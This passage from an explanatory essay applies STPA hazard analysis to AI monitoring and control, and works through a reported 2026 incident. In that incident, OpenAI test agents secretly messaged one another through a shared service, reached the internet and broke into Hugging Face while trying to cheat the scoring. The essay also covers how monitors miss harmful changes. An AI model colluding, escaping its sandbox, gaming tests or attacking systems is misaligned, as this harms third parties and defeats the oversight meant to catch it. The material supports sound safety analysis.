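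Suppose four safeguards each miss 10% of harmful changes, and their misses are independent. One harmful change in 10,000 gets past all four. If each safeguard's miss rate doubles to 20%, the system's miss rate rises sixteenfold, to 16 in 10,000, but someone who checked only one safeguard would see only the doubling.

In another pattern, the laboratory replaces its model, but the monitor's settings still suit the old one. In the next, as the agent writes more of the code and the tests, its habits become the standard for judging its later work. Finally, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before its code tends to confirm what the agent intended instead of judging the code afresh. This could happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time.

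None of this is evidence that such erosion has happened at any company. Carlucci and colleagues worked from descriptions of how people are supposed to work, whereas FRAM calls for observing how they actually work. FRAM also assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it isn't designed for an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

The results also depend on the analysts. Carlucci and colleagues say that other people working from the same documents would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios and another copy of it to group them into roughly 30 types. They checked the output but warn that using the model may have affected which scenarios they considered. In their view, the methods still require judgement, but they let others see the judgements an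 analyst made.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but many began exchanging messages through a shared service for installing software, found a way onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research produced the report after six days at OpenAI.

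The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many could already work out the expected answer, but they thought the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scoring. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how answers were obtained, so the agents had a faulty process model of their own.

OpenAI's technical report attributes the behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", by which it means impossible tasks, persistent agents and the influence of messages from other agents. That list covers only the models' behaviour. Adding what the company's reports say about the surrounding system gives six conditions:

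| Condition | Evidence that it mattered |
|---|---|
| Some tasks appeared impossible | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board |
| The agents rarely gave up | Agents that did more reasoning were more likely to join the board |
| The agents shared a service with a route to the internet | It carried their messages and gave them a way out |
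| The test ran with reduced safeguards | In a later experiment, the system prompt and scaffold that customers get could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure |
| No monitor was reading the agents' reasoning in these tests | OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in |
| Early signs didn't lead to a lasting stop | Staff had noticed message-board activity in late May and again in late June |

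Removing any of several conditions would probably have prevented the attack, but nobody has rerun the events with one condition changed at a time. The estimate for the monitor comes from OpenAI itself, which improved its monitoring with hindsight. The hundredfold reduction comes from preliminary work that changed the prompt and the scaffold together, so it doesn't separate their effects.

Making each agent a hundred times less likely to misbehave would not necessarily make such an attack a hundred times rarer. One agent started the main message board, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours. Because agents recruited one another, a modest reduction might have prevented the group from forming at all, or even after a large one, the few agents that still misbehaved might have been enough to start it.

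OpenAI's responses fit three of STPA's four types of unsafe control action. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the test, but the staff on call advised that they didn't need to stop it. In early July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI repaired the shared service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders in charge of the response hadn't yet understood the message board, so the interruption ended too soon. OpenAI began stopping the tests too late, after an alert on 19 July, about a week after the break-in.

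Poor feedback helps explain the premature restart, since one team had seen the warning signs in May but the leaders didn't grasp their significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of them should have led to an earlier response.

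OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The technical report also sets a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of the first sign, so a pause could take up to an hour even if everyone meets the targets. An hour is short compared with an attack that developed over several days, but some individual steps were faster. At one point, an agent gave a hesitating partner six minutes to go ahead.

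### Whether STPA would have predicted it

The incident fits STPA's categories well, but this is not evidence that an analyst would have foreseen it. The four categories cover nearly every way a command can go wrong, so almost any accident will fit at least one. An analyst who knows what happened can also pick out the relevant scenario from the hundreds that an analysis may generate.

Mylius's scenario about notes in files, published in 2025, comes closest to an advance warning. The OpenAI agents' unauthorised communication often began in much the same way, when an agent left a note for its own use and other agents found it. But his scenario concerned one agent carrying information from task to task, and he didn't single it out as especially likely.

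In Carlucci and colleagues' STPA diagram, the coding agent is a single box. Their background material mentions that copies of a model might find unmonitored ways to communicate, but the diagram has no arrow between agents, and the procedure's questions are about the arrows. An analyst using that diagram could easily have missed a group of cooperating agents. An arrow for messages between agents would have led the analyst to ask who could see those messages and who could stop them.

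In a fair test, analysts would examine a deployment, seal their list of scenarios, and compare it with the following year's incidents. They would also need to count the scenarios that did not occur, because a long enough list will include almost any incident. To compare methods, researchers could give several teams the same system description, have some use STPA and others hold an ordinary expert workshop, and count the serious hazards each team finds per hour of work. Neither Mylius nor Carlucci and colleagues ran such a comparison, so their papers can't show how much STPA adds to what a good team would find without it.

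### From scenarios to tests

STPA is easier to justify as a way of planning experiments, because each scenario about the company's monitor suggests a variable to change and an outcome to measure.

| Scenario | Vary | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| The log arrives late | The delay before the monitor sees an action | Harmful changes that go live before the pause |
| Managers are slow to approve a pause | How many people must approve it | Time from alarm to pause |
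| False alarms swamp the reviewer | Alarms per hour | Planted errors that the reviewer misses |
| The laboratory replaces its model | The old or the new model, with the same monitor | Share of harmful changes that the monitor catches |

The company could test the most worrying of these factors in a factorial design. The analysis is a reason to vary the monitor's accuracy and the release delay together, which a team evaluating only the monitor would probably not do. The analysis also suggests the direction of some effects. Shortening the log delay should never make this pause less effective, but a more sensitive monitor could do harm if it floods the reviewer with false alarms.

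The analysis can't show how large any of these effects are or how likely each scenario is. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately don't rank their hazards, because they would need records of incidents, alarms and review times that companies don't publish. They add that there are no past cases of catastrophic loss of control from which to estimate a rate.

A company may already have the data to predict the effect of an ordinary timing problem. Suppose its tests show that the monitor catches 90% of harmful changes, and its logs show that 30% of pauses arrive after the code has gone live. Then the monitor should stop about 0.90 × 0.70 = 63% of harmful changes. This estimate assumes that pauses for harmful code will take about as long to arrive as past pauses did. If reviewers need longer to confirm the most harmful changes, the real figure will be lower. The company can check this by planting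 a few such changes and timing the response.
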